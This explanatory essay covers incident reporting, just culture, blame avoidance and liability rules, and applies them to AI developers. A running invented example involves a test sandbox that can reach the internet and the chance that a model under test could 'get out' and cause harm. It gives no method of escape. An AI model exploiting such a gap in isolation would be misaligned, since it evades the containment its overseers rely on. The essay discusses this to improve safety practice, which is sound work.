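# Liability, blame avoidance and safety reporting: when organisations put compliance before design improvement

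## How incident reports, liability and compliance are connected

Organisations that run hazardous systems, such as airlines, hospitals and chemical plants, rely on reports of failures and near misses to find weaknesses in those systems. Liability and compliance both put outside pressure on this reporting. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused, gives an organisation a reason to prevent harm, but also a reason to avoid creating documents that a court might later see. Compliance work is done to show that the organisation has met a rule or standard. It can expose a neglected problem, but it can also produce paperwork without any improvement to the system. Companies that develop AI systems now face the same pressures over their own failures.

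An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Some sources count near misses as incidents too, including *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013). The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide to investigating failures in health care, estimates that near misses are 10 to 300 times as frequent as the harmful events they precede. Many are undramatic. *Near-misses predict future incidents* (2026), a bulletin from the American chemical-safety body CCPS, lists an instrument out of calibration and an out-of-date operating procedure as examples.

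In an invented example, an AI company tests new models on a closed set of computers that should have no internet connection, so that a model that does something harmful during a test cannot affect anyone outside. An engineer discovers that the computers can reach the internet through a server from which the team downloads software. No model has used the route and nobody has come to harm, so this is a near miss. The engineer can close the route that afternoon and tell no one, file a report, or ask for a new item on the checklist that staff go through before each test. If the company hears of the problem, it can redesign the isolation so that nobody has to remember to check it.

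### From the event to a better design

A near miss makes a system safer only if someone notices it, records it and reports it to a person with the power to act. Someone then has to investigate, the organisation has to change the design, and someone has to check that the change worked. Researchers divide this process differently. Drupsteen and colleagues count eleven steps in four stages, while *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), which draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, has seven stages. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety specialists, has five, and states that learning fails unless the organisation completes every step. Even an excellent analysis does not count as learning if the system and people's behaviour stay the same.

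Drupsteen and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the potential learning from incidents organisations lose. They asked Dutch safety professionals how well their organisations carried out each step of the learning process, and analysed 303 complete answers from seven sectors. Some 65% thought that their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% that it planned remedies well, 51% that it carried them out well and 38% that it evaluated them well. Multiplying these shares gives 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.08, and the researchers concluded that organisations use less than 10% of what they could learn. That figure should be treated with caution, because the percentages count respondents, not incidents, and multiplying them assumes that a firm that investigates well is no more likely than any other to follow through. If the same firms do everything well, the share that completes every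 step could be as high as 38%. The steady decline from one step to the next is a more reliable finding. Respondents most often named the last step, evaluation, as the main bottleneck (20%), closely followed by reporting (19%), although 98% said that their organisation had a formal arrangement for reporting.

Each link can fail in a different way. People stop noticing a fault when they regard it as part of the job, and ESReDA mentions that people in some lines of work believe accidents are normal. Deadlines make this worse. An engineer who has to finish a test before a product launch has little reason to look for an outside connection that the test doesn't depend on.

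According to ESReDA, people report less when they have to do it in their breaks or after hours, and some hold back because they expect the report to be used in litigation. The engineer who fixed the flaw without reporting it improved one test environment, but the company's other environments may have the same flaw, and nobody else knows to look for it. Colleagues can pass on part of the lesson by word of mouth. Sanne (2008), in *Incident reporting or storytelling?*, did fieldwork among Swedish railway maintenance technicians, who filed few formal reports, and examined the role of informal storytelling in their work. A story can warn a colleague, but it is much less likely to reach the person who could change the equipment.

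Fear of discipline and loss of standing discourages staff from reporting incidents. *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (Harvey and Cregan, 2023), a review for the Canadian railways, lists shame, blame and disciplinary action among the deterrents. Vijayan, in *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, found laboratory workers extremely reluctant to report for fear of blame and stigma, but interviewed only fifteen of them and five aviation workers, too few to establish how common this is. The usual remedy is a just culture, a policy that lets people report honest mistakes without punishment while the employer still punishes reckless or malicious acts. Some employers unintentionally discourage reporting, because a bonus for a low accident rate or a campaign for 1,000 days without an accident rewards staff for not reporting. Employers who never respond to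 reports also discourage reporting, because staff conclude that their reports have vanished into what both ESReDA and the National Patient Safety Foundation call a "black hole".

Once an incident has been reported, concern for reputation can affect the investigation, because an organisation in public view is under pressure to give a quick answer and an individual's mistake is the quickest. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, in a 2015 passage that the National Patient Safety Foundation quotes, warned that disciplining the person at fault gives "a false sense of confidence", because the root cause probably remains. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Most press coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at a phone. American federal investigators identified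 the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but they also faulted the company for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and doing too little about the inattention that automation induces. An inquiry that considered only the driver's phone use would have led to a dismissal and left the next driver working under the same conditions.

Design changes cost money and take time. In three companies that Drupsteen and colleagues studied closely, planned actions got lost among the many others from audits and earlier investigations, and the companies did what time and budget allowed. This was often something short-term that left the more complex underlying causes unaddressed. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, notes that organisations have little time to weigh alternatives straight after an incident and sometimes choose a poor one. The National Patient Safety Foundation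 cites recommendations to finish a review within 30 to 45 days, because delay exposes more patients to the same hazard. A hospital can rewrite a policy in that time but may not be able to replace its infusion pumps, so the Foundation accepts weaker measures until stronger ones are ready.

The last step, checking whether actions worked, fails when whoever asks for evidence accepts proof that something was done. The National Patient Safety Foundation distinguishes a process measure, which confirms that staff carried out an action, from an outcome measure, which shows whether the action worked. If a hospital introduces new technology to make staff clean their hands, a process measure might be 95% compliance across 100 observed encounters with patients, and an outcome measure might be a 20% fall in the infections that staff pass on. The process measure is quicker to collect and looks good in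 an audit. In their three case studies, Drupsteen and colleagues found no company that evaluated whether its actions had prevented further incidents.

### The hierarchy of controls

A company can nearly always point to some corrective action, which means anything it does in response to a report, audit or investigation. A design change is narrower. It alters the system to remove a hazard or make it less likely to cause harm, rather than adding a new instruction, warning or form. Safety engineers have long used a ranking of remedies to tell the two apart. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US government's institute for occupational safety research, lists five levels in order of general effectiveness. The levels apply to the invented case roughly as follows.

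| Level | What it does | In the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard at its source | Run the tests on machines with no physical link to any outside network |
| Substitution | Replaces the source of the hazard with something safer | Swap the download server for a fixed local copy of the software |
| Engineering control | Puts a barrier between the hazard and people | Block outside traffic at a device that neither the testers nor the model can alter |
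| Administrative control | Changes how people work | Add the checklist item, or train staff to look for open connections |
| Personal protective equipment | Shields the exposed person | No close equivalent; outsiders would have to rely on their own computer security |

The top three work without much human action, whereas procedures and protective gear need constant effort from workers and their supervisors. One test of a response is therefore whether it would still protect anyone if the staff forgot about it. A checklist item fails this test because it protects people only in the weeks when someone reads it and does the check. Dobbe, citing the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, argues that checklists for designers and stricter procedures for operators can even make safety worse.

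Cost explains much of the attraction of the lower levels of the hierarchy of controls. NIOSH notes that engineering controls can cost more at the start, although they tend to be cheaper to run over the years. Elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still being developed, and among the hardest to add later, when most reports arrive. By the time the engineer finds the open connection, other teams may depend on that download server, which would make it harder to change, while adding a line to a checklist costs nothing that quarter.

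Health care has its own version of the ranking, which the American veterans' health service modelled on the NIOSH hierarchy in 2001 and the National Patient Safety Foundation recommends. Physical changes and fittings that connect only the correct way count as "stronger" actions, checklists and software alerts as "intermediate", and warnings, new policies and ordinary training as "weaker". The Foundation wants at least one stronger or intermediate action from every review, so a hospital could meet the minimum with a checklist alone, as could an AI company that borrowed the scheme. The stronger class also includes "tangible involvement by leadership", which can involve a director touring the wards without any change to equipment.

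A remedy's rank also predicts its effectiveness only in general. A misconfigured network barrier protects less than a checklist that people follow, so organisations still need to measure whether a high-ranking remedy works.

### What the law adds

Two rules determine when a company has to pay for harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused, however much care it took. In a negligence case, whether the company was careful enough depends partly on what it knew. A dated report of the open connection would help an injured party if the company then did nothing for months, but it would help the company if a prompt redesign followed. Under strict liability the company owes the money in either case, so the report matters less, though it may still affect the size of an award.

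Such papers reach the other side through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can obtain the other's internal documents. Legal privilege is the rule that keeps certain communications with lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, out of discovery. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so opposing lawyers could still ask the engineer under oath whether the machines could reach the internet. But an analysis that safety staff write as part of their ordinary jobs usually has weaker protection than one that lawyers commission for a lawsuit. A worried company therefore has a reason to route its investigations through the legal department, where fewer engineers will read them. The Human Diver, a blog on diving safety, describes insurers and workshops urging people to call a lawyer and stop talking so that the material stays privileged, and complains about the defensiveness that follows.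 This is one practitioner's account of a small field, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how widespread it is. Dobbe, again drawing on Dekker, adds that an organisation can't spend the same money on both legal protection and improvements.

Lawmakers can weaken these incentives through protected reports and safe harbours. A protected report is a safety report that, by law or agreement, nobody may use to punish the person or body that made it. A safe harbour is a rule that shields an organisation from a penalty or from liability if it meets stated conditions. Safe harbours tie liability to compliance, which gives organisations a financial reason to meet the conditions. Whether they also make systems safer depends on what the conditions require. If a company can satisfy them with a document, they may encourage only blame avoidance, which means acting to reduce one's chance of being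 held responsible, whether or not the risk of harm goes down.

### The employee and the company as reporters

An engineer who tells the company about an open connection faces different risks from a company that tells a regulator or the public about it. The engineer may be reprimanded, lose the goodwill of whoever set up the server, and spend an evening filling in a form. The company risks lawsuits, penalties and lost customers. ESReDA advises anyone looking for under-reporting to examine reports to the authorities as well as the firm's internal database, because reports to a regulator show patterns across an industry that no single firm can see, and in some industries the law requires them.

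A safeguard for one reporter, whether the engineer or the company, may not protect the other. If the company promises never to discipline the engineer, its own exposure in court does not change. A law that kept the company's report out of court would remove that exposure, but it might also deprive an injured person of evidence they need, and it would favour the party that had the money and authority to redesign the isolation.

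The two sets of incentives also interact. Once the engineer files the report, the company knows about the hazard, and a lawyer can later prove that it knew. A manager worried about this may ask staff to telephone instead of writing things down, so employees whom nobody has threatened with punishment stop filing written reports because the company fears lawsuits. Alternatively, the company may welcome the report, redesign the isolation within a month and test it, but publish nothing, while a competitor goes on running its own tests through the same kind of download server.

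## The view that blame stops organisations from learning

Many safety researchers believe that an organisation learns less from a failure when it looks for someone to blame. The psychologist James Reason set out this view in the 1990s in his work on organisational accidents, which happen when several people's unsafe acts combine with weaknesses in a hazardous system. David Marx, an aircraft engineer who became a lawyer, developed it for hospitals. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarises it in a lesson that Dobbe quotes: "Blame is the enemy of safety." Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also worked as a pilot, shares their concern but thinks Reason and Marx are too confident that a clear line separates acceptable from culpable conduct.

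### Why punishment costs an organisation information

The argument starts from the claim that the way an organisation designs its work helps cause errors. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, held that "the best people can make the worst errors", and that most remedies lie with technical managers and regulators, because they control the conditions in which other people work. For example, a company can respond to wiring mistakes by telling its technicians to concentrate harder, or it can use colour coding and male and female adapters, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* mentions as ways to make such mistakes less likely.

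The people who made an error usually know most about these causes. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, a guide for hospital executives, describes a new member of staff drawing blood on a ward early in the morning. The bright lights annoy the patient, so she switches them off quickly and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although she knows the rules require her to label them at the bedside. A nurse puts down an unlabelled tube nearby. The newcomer mistakes it for one of her own that has rolled away and labels it too, and the patient later has a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion. The hospital could discover from its records that a tube had the wrong name on it, but only the newcomer could explain about the lights and the stray tube. Her explanation might lead the hospital to install a device that prints labels at the bedside.

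Marx asks what she would have said if she had expected discipline for breaking the rule. She might have insisted that she followed the procedure and had no idea how the mix-up happened. Such rule-breaking is common. Marx reports that at one American airline, more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, mostly because shortcuts had become normal and the workforce didn't realise how much risk they added. An employer who punishes all deliberate deviations will hear very little about them. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, similarly says that criminal charges "do not deter people from making errors, but rather from reporting them". People clearly have a motive to stay silent, but how much fear reduces reporting in practice has to be measured.

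Marx thinks punishment can deter someone who consciously disregards a risk, but has little or no effect on someone who doesn't intend to make a mistake. He also quotes the opposing case from the commentary on the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. People who know they may be punished for carelessness have another reason to think before they act. Marx replies that aviation and industrial safety programmes greatly reduced accidents by letting employees come forward, but his reply includes no figures for them. This is the weakest step in the argument, since fear could make staff both more careful and less candid, and the balance may differ between jobs. Reason offers some support from psychology. Delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and can cause resentment, and most disciplinary hearings take place long after the error.

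Blame also affects how an organisation uses the information it has. Reason describes organisations that repeat whatever relieves their anxiety, whether or not it works. Writing another procedure or retraining the culprit shows that management has done something, and blaming front-line staff deflects attention from the organisation as a whole. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson wants investigators to focus on finding out why events and errors occurred, "not identifying whom to punish". She discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed to contain hot gas. Some people had known for years that the backup seal did not provide real redundancy, but nobody entered this in the relevant NASA centre's database, and those who decided to launch did not know it. Leveson asks why the agency chose that design, why it missed the flaw during development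 and whether another design would have worked, questions that an inquiry will not reach if it stops once it has found a culprit.

### Separating error from recklessness

Organisations can learn from errors without excusing every unsafe act. Reason wrote that a no-blame culture is "neither feasible nor desirable", because a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage or working drunk, deserve severe sanctions. Front-line workers know who habitually bends the rules, and they lose respect for a disciplinary system that lets those colleagues continue. A just culture therefore needs a way to tell honest mistakes from conduct that deserves punishment.

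Marx distinguishes three kinds of conduct in an interview with the American patient-safety website PSNet, *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that people have persuaded themselves is safe or justified, such as a nurse skipping the second identity check because she knows the patient. Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way, such as drunk driving. He thinks only recklessness calls for punishment. For at-risk behaviour he recommends coaching and better system design, although someone who keeps putting patients in danger may eventually have to leave. His 2001 guide had no at-risk category, which would have described the newcomer who mislabelled the tube better than the labels it gave her. It classed her as negligent and as a deliberate rule-breaker, though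 not as reckless, because she saw no significant danger in what she did.

In this scheme the outcome doesn't affect the judgement. Marx contrasts it with a Texas hospital's points system for medication errors. An error added 5 points if it did no harm and 70 if the patient died, on top of points for the type of error and drug. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job for gross negligence, so one error followed by a death was enough. Marx calculates that an intoxicated nurse whose mistake did no harm might score only 10 to 20 points. He would treat her as reckless, and would look for the causes of the mistake made by the nurse whose patient died.

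Reason turned the same kind of judgement into a decision tree. Investigators ask whether the person intended both the act and its consequences, which would suggest sabotage. They ask about drink and drugs, and whether the person knowingly broke a safe operating procedure. If so, they check whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, because staff sometimes have to ignore a bad procedure to get the job done. They then apply the substitution test, which Reason credits to Neil Johnston, by asking whether someone else with comparable qualifications and experience would have behaved any differently, given how events looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", blame serves no purpose. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

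In the invented AI company, the person to judge is the colleague who set up the download server and left it able to pass traffic to the internet. She meant to install the server but not to open a route, and no procedure required her to check for one. Suppose the server software forwards traffic unless somebody turns forwarding off, and nobody on the team had needed to know this. Another engineer with the same training, instructions and deadline would probably have left the route open too. Disciplining her would leave the default in place for the next person who installs a server, but changing it would prevent the same mistake.

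Different facts would change the answer. Perhaps the whole team sometimes opens the route because downloads are slow, and everyone assumes a model under test could never find it. That is at-risk behaviour, and the company should fix the slow downloads and explain the danger. Or perhaps she knew that the next test involved a model trained to break into computers, disabled the network block to save herself an hour, and recorded that it was still working. Few of her peers would have done that, and on Marx's principle she deserves the same punishment whether or not the model used the connection.

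The example of slow downloads shows a limitation of the substitution test. The test compares a person with her peers, so it clears everyone in a team where everyone takes a dangerous shortcut. This is reasonable as a decision about discipline, but it doesn't make the shortcut safe. Reason also regards some people who fail the test as largely blameless. The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the 1988 Clapham Junction rail disaster in London fails it because he had bad working habits, but Reason largely excuses him because he had mostly taught himself, without adequate training or supervision. Reason estimates from experience, without citing a count, that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts belong in the blameless group. A stricter judge using the same tree would arrive at a lower figure.

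### Who draws the line

British Airways had a similar rule in the 1990s. Staff who reported a safety incident would face discipline only in rare cases, when they had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent employee with their training and experience would have taken. Under the order that set out this policy, which Reason reproduces, the test was applied "in the Company's opinion", so the airline itself decided who had failed it.

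Dekker's objection concerns that last condition. "Culpability does not inhere in the act," he writes, because people assign it afterwards. To answer each question in a decision tree, someone has to make a further judgement, such as what counts as intent and what evidence would prove it. Anyone who calls a departure from procedure a "violation" has already assumed that the worker was wrong and the rule was right, though people in operational jobs constantly adapt written instructions to unforeseen conditions. He gives the example of a surgeon who moved from Britain to New Zealand and faced manslaughter charges after three patients died during or just after his operations. A professional college had found serious deficiencies in his work. But the hospital also had poor quality control, and by the surgeon's account it gave him medical students as assistants instead of regular junior staff. Surgeons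 do not necessarily undergo anything like the proficiency check that airline pilots take every six months. If the authorities treat the deaths as a problem of training or staffing instead of punishing one surgeon for a crime, they have a reason to change how hospitals prepare and support all surgeons.

The same difficulty affects legal protection for people who report. A European Union directive of 2003 barred member states from prosecuting people for incidents they had reported, except in cases of gross negligence. As Dekker points out, each state's courts decide what counts as gross negligence. An air traffic controller deciding whether to report an incident can't know in advance whether a judge will find gross negligence.

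Marx concedes part of this in the PSNet interview, where he says that local culture determines which acts count as reckless. Everybody would condemn a surgeon who entered an operating theatre without scrubbing, but the same surgeon might clean his hands only half the time on ward rounds without anyone objecting. When Marx's firm presented hospital staff with a doctor and a nurse who had each failed to clean their hands, staff thought accountability should mean radically different things for the two. The same conduct can therefore be judged reckless or not depending on the person's standing.

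Dekker proposes three steps, which Dobbe summarises. An organisation first designs a process for handling adverse events, separate from performance reviews, with explicit reasons and a right of appeal. It then decides who sits on the panel, which should include impartial people from across the organisation and someone who understands the work. Finally, it decides who chooses them. At the AI company, the panel might include an engineer who runs similar tests for another team. But if the executive responsible for the product launch picks the members, the engineers will expect the panel to find an individual at fault, because a finding against the test environment would delay the launch.

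These steps are closer to Reason's scheme than Dekker's criticism suggests, because Reason had already proposed that a "jury" of the person's peers answer the harder questions. A fair panel also needs a standard, and the substitution test is a reasonable one. Dekker also addresses how to select the jury, which Reason leaves open. Neither scheme can protect the engineer from an outside prosecutor, who does not have to accept the panel's conclusion.

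### From aviation and medicine to AI

Dobbe applied these ideas to AI in a 2022 chapter built on seven of Leveson's lessons about automated systems. He considers the lesson about blame the most crucial. He warns that when responsibility for AI systems is unclear, finger-pointing can distract people from how an accident happened. He recommends audits that do not punish and reporting systems that people are not afraid to use. He also takes from Dekker the choice between paying for improvements and paying for legal protection. The invented company might have to choose between a month of engineers' time to rebuild the isolation and a month of lawyers' time to prepare a defence in case someone sues. Dobbe doesn't show how companies divide their budgets, and a rich one could pay for both. The contrast is more convincing as a point about attention, because the engineers who could explain the flaw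 may be the same people the lawyers ask to say little.

Two car crashes in Dobbe's chapter illustrate the difference between faulting a driver and faulting a design. In one, in 2016, a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in Florida when his car hit a lorry crossing the road. In its first statement, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged with their hands on the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers. But it also found that the car's design, which another warning to drivers would not have changed, allowed long periods of inattention and let the driver use the system in ways that contradicted Tesla's guidance.

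After the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the same board faulted both the test driver, who was meant to take over if the automation failed, and the company, whose failings it described as "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, reports that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. It stresses that the car's software had failed to recognise the person it hit.

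Kroll and colleagues describe the driver as a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the responsibility when a larger system that they had limited control over fails. Elish applied the idea to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. She argued that the main causes lay in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification covered, so only the pilot was left to blame. Similarly, a nurse whose job is to check a hospital chatbot's advice could be blamed for missing its recommendation of a dangerous drug. Dobbe cites critics who fear that legal requirements for human oversight of AI will produce more such cases.

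The substitution test is hard to apply to the Tempe driver. Almost anyone's attention would wander during hours of watching a car drive itself, and Kroll and colleagues consider human backups to automation generally ineffective for that reason. Looking at a phone is more of a choice than letting attention wander. Whether it was at-risk or reckless depends on what other test drivers did and what their supervisors tolerated. The safety board found that supervision was ineffective.

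### Does the view excuse the powerful?

If the engineer's mistake can be traced to her manager's deadline, the deadline can be traced to the launch date, and the launch date to competition from other companies. Each person can say that anyone in their position would have done the same, and nobody is held responsible. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why this is a serious worry. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities concerning a new subsystem. The company told regulators that the subsystem had worked well on a military tanker, but it did not tell pilots about key differences, and fatal accidents followed. Describing this only as a system failure would leave out the people who decided to skip the checks.

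In *Just Culture*, the book from which Dobbe takes the three steps, Dekker responds to the suspicion that a just culture lets people escape accountability. He thinks people can be accountable in more than one way. An organisation can ask who broke a rule and what penalty they deserve, or, as he puts it in his earlier article, what to do about the problem and who must carry out the changes. The second kind often falls on people higher in the hierarchy, because a nurse or a test driver can't order new equipment. Marx similarly holds a surgeon accountable for the quality of the surgeon's choices, and the hospital for the harm. He also separates compensation from discipline and points to New Zealand, where a public scheme pays patients injured by medical errors and the authorities deal separately with reckless doctors.

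These replies show that the theory doesn't have to excuse executives. Reviewers can apply Reason's tree to a decision to skip a safety check as easily as to a wiring mistake. In practice, though, reviewers usually work for those executives, and Marx's finding that attitudes to doctors and nurses differ suggests that rank will influence them. The case for protecting the engineer is also stronger than the case for protecting her employer. Both may conceal a failure for fear of the consequences, but the company has the authority to redesign the test environment and the engineer usually doesn't. Sparing her from punishment therefore doesn't settle how much the company should pay if someone is hurt.

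### Can a company install a culture?

Reason claimed that managers could "socially engineer" a safety culture by building and assembling its components. The sociologist Susan Silbey criticised this way of thinking in 2009. According to Kroll and colleagues, she argued that culture is a set of norms and meanings with a history, shaped by who holds power, and that engineers often treat it like an operating system they can install. An AI company could copy an airline's reporting policy word for word and get different results, because its staff have learned from experience what happens to people who delay a launch.

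Reason anticipated some of this. He knew that many social scientists regard culture as something an organisation is, rather than something it has, but he sided on limited grounds with managers, who take the second view. Following the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, he accepted that nobody can reliably change adults' values according to a plan, but thought that managers can change practices, such as how they respond to a report. This claim is easier to defend than the engineering language suggests. It also implies that a policy document or a training course is poor evidence of a just culture. PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality* describes a health system that put 350 of its leaders through an eight-hour session with Marx on how to classify other people's conduct. Such a course can teach the definitions, but ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior*,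 from an American patient-safety organisation, describes leaders who can recite them correctly while their personnel policies still impose unjust discipline.

Kroll and colleagues add that permission to speak has little value without influence over decisions. They cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the rest of the team regarded the dissent as a formality. Before the *Challenger* launch, a few engineers repeatedly warned about the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from determining the decision. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to agree in advance that certain concerns will be decisive, even if that means a short-term loss. Without such an agreement, an engineer at the invented AI company could report the open connection and be thanked for it, yet the next test could still begin that evening on the same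 computers.

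## The view that liability makes organisations build safer systems

A company has a reason to spend too little on safety if other people bear the cost of its accidents. Liability moves that cost onto the company. Many economists argue that this makes safer designs worth buying, without anyone telling the company which to choose. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, has applied it to AI. The theory concerns companies more than their staff, so it doesn't conflict with a just culture.

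### How paying for harm changes a design decision

The expected harm from a hazard is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A company that has to pay for all of it should go on buying safety measures until the next dollar would save less than a dollar of expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give the standard version for a manufacturer that spends x on care for each unit it makes. If r(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending and E(h) is the average size of the harm, strict liability makes the company's cost of care and harm per unit

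x + r(x)E(h).

The probability falls as x rises, but each dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The company's total cost is therefore lowest at the level of care, x*, where one more dollar saves one dollar of expected harm, or −r′(x*)E(h) = 1. Accidents and their prevention cost society the same total, so the level of care that minimises the company's cost also minimises society's.

Negligence leads to the same level of care if courts know x* and use it as their standard. A company that spends less than x* pays for both its care and the harm. One that spends x* pays only for its care and gains nothing by spending more, while the remaining harm falls on the victims. Courts need to know more under negligence, because they have to judge what an adequate design would have been, whereas under strict liability they only have to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. Shavell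 (1980) compared the incentives under the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, assuming that the legal system costs nothing to run and that the parties are indifferent to risk, neither of which is true of actual lawsuits.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI company whose test computers can reach the internet faces a 4% chance each year that a model will get out and cause $50 million of harm. Rebuilding the isolation would cost $0.8 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. The company could instead spend $0.3 million a year on paperwork, such as risk assessments and signed checklists, that leaves the chance at 4%. Under strict liability, doing nothing costs the company an average of $2.0 million a year (4% of $50 million). Paperwork raises this to $2.3 million, because the company still has to pay for the same harm. Rebuilding lowers it to $1.3 million ($0.8 million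 plus 1% of $50 million), so the company rebuilds. Halving the remaining risk would save another $0.25 million a year, and the company would do it only if it cost less than that.

### Why liability might suit AI

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation controls a hazard better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. For AI, the first favours liability. To write a rule for test environments, a regulator would have to find out what new models can do, how engineers use the network and what a redesign would cost, much of which the developer already knows. Strict liability lets the developer act on that knowledge without a detailed rule that would go out of date when the models change.

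Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should have the leading role. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw it mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil thinks liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people. His magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American law applies strict liability to such activities because they are uncommon and can endanger others even when done carefully. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a longer law-review article, identifies two shortcomings of current American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which a defendant pays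 on top of compensation.

Shavell's other considerations are less favourable to this view. A company can't pay out more than it has. If the invented company had only $10 million, an accident could cost it no more than that, so doing nothing would cost $0.4 million a year and the redesign $0.9 million. It would redesign only if it had at least about $27 million to lose. Victims may also be unable to trace the harm to the company, or may not sue. If they recovered their losses in only half of cases, doing nothing would cost a solvent company $1.0 million a year and the redesign $1.05 million, so it would again leave the connection open.

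Shavell's 1983 working paper concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, rather than rely on liability alone. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using both liability and regulation is generally best. Neither is necessarily better than the other, because regulators lack perfect information and liability deters less when companies escape lawsuits or can't pay. An AI system capable of causing a catastrophe presents both difficulties, since its developer knows more than any regulator and couldn't pay for the damage.

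Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes punitive damages that would make developers pay for this risk after smaller accidents. Suppose the open connection also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million a year, five times the figure for the ordinary accident, but the company will never pay it. A court could add $250 million to the $50 million in damages after an ordinary accident. Because such an accident has a 4% chance of happening each year, the extra sum costs the company an average of $10 million a year, so it has to take the catastrophe into account before one happens. According to Harvard Law School's notice of a talk he gave there, *Tort Law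 as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil combines this with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and the amount of insurance would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

The company now saves most by preventing whatever triggers the damages. Weil concedes "a potential Goodhart problem", in which a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Developers might eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. In the example, a cheap filter that cut the chance of the ordinary accident to 1% would save the company $9 million a year in expected payments even if it left the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to reduce the smaller harm further would also reduce the uninsurable risk. A court would have to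 work out which measures do this and estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Both tasks require the technical knowledge that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When courts judge the documents

The effect of a negligence rule depends on how courts judge care. If they judge the design itself correctly, the invented company is liable if it has left the connection open but not if it has rebuilt the isolation. Doing nothing then costs $2.0 million, the paperwork costs $2.3 million and the redesign costs only the $0.8 million spent on it, so the company chooses the redesign.

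But few judges or jurors have built a test environment, and they may find a file of risk assessments easier to evaluate than a network. Suppose they judge care by documents, so that after an accident a company has an 80% chance of being held liable without the paperwork and a 20% chance with it. Doing nothing then costs 80% of $2.0 million, or $1.6 million. The redesign costs $0.8 million plus 80% of the remaining $0.5 million of expected harm, or $1.2 million. The paperwork costs $0.3 million plus 20% of $2.0 million, or $0.7 million. Doing both also costs $1.2 million, so the company buys only the paperwork and leaves the connection open.

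| Average yearly cost to the company ($ million) | Do nothing | Paperwork | Redesign | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | Redesign |
| Negligence, courts judge the design correctly | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | Redesign |
| Negligence, courts judge the documents | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Paperwork |

The paperwork in the last row serves only to avoid blame. The paperwork and the expected harm together cost $2.3 million a year. The company pays $0.7 million of this, and the people it harms bear the other $1.6 million. Those people would be better off if the company had done nothing, because they would have a much better chance of compensation.

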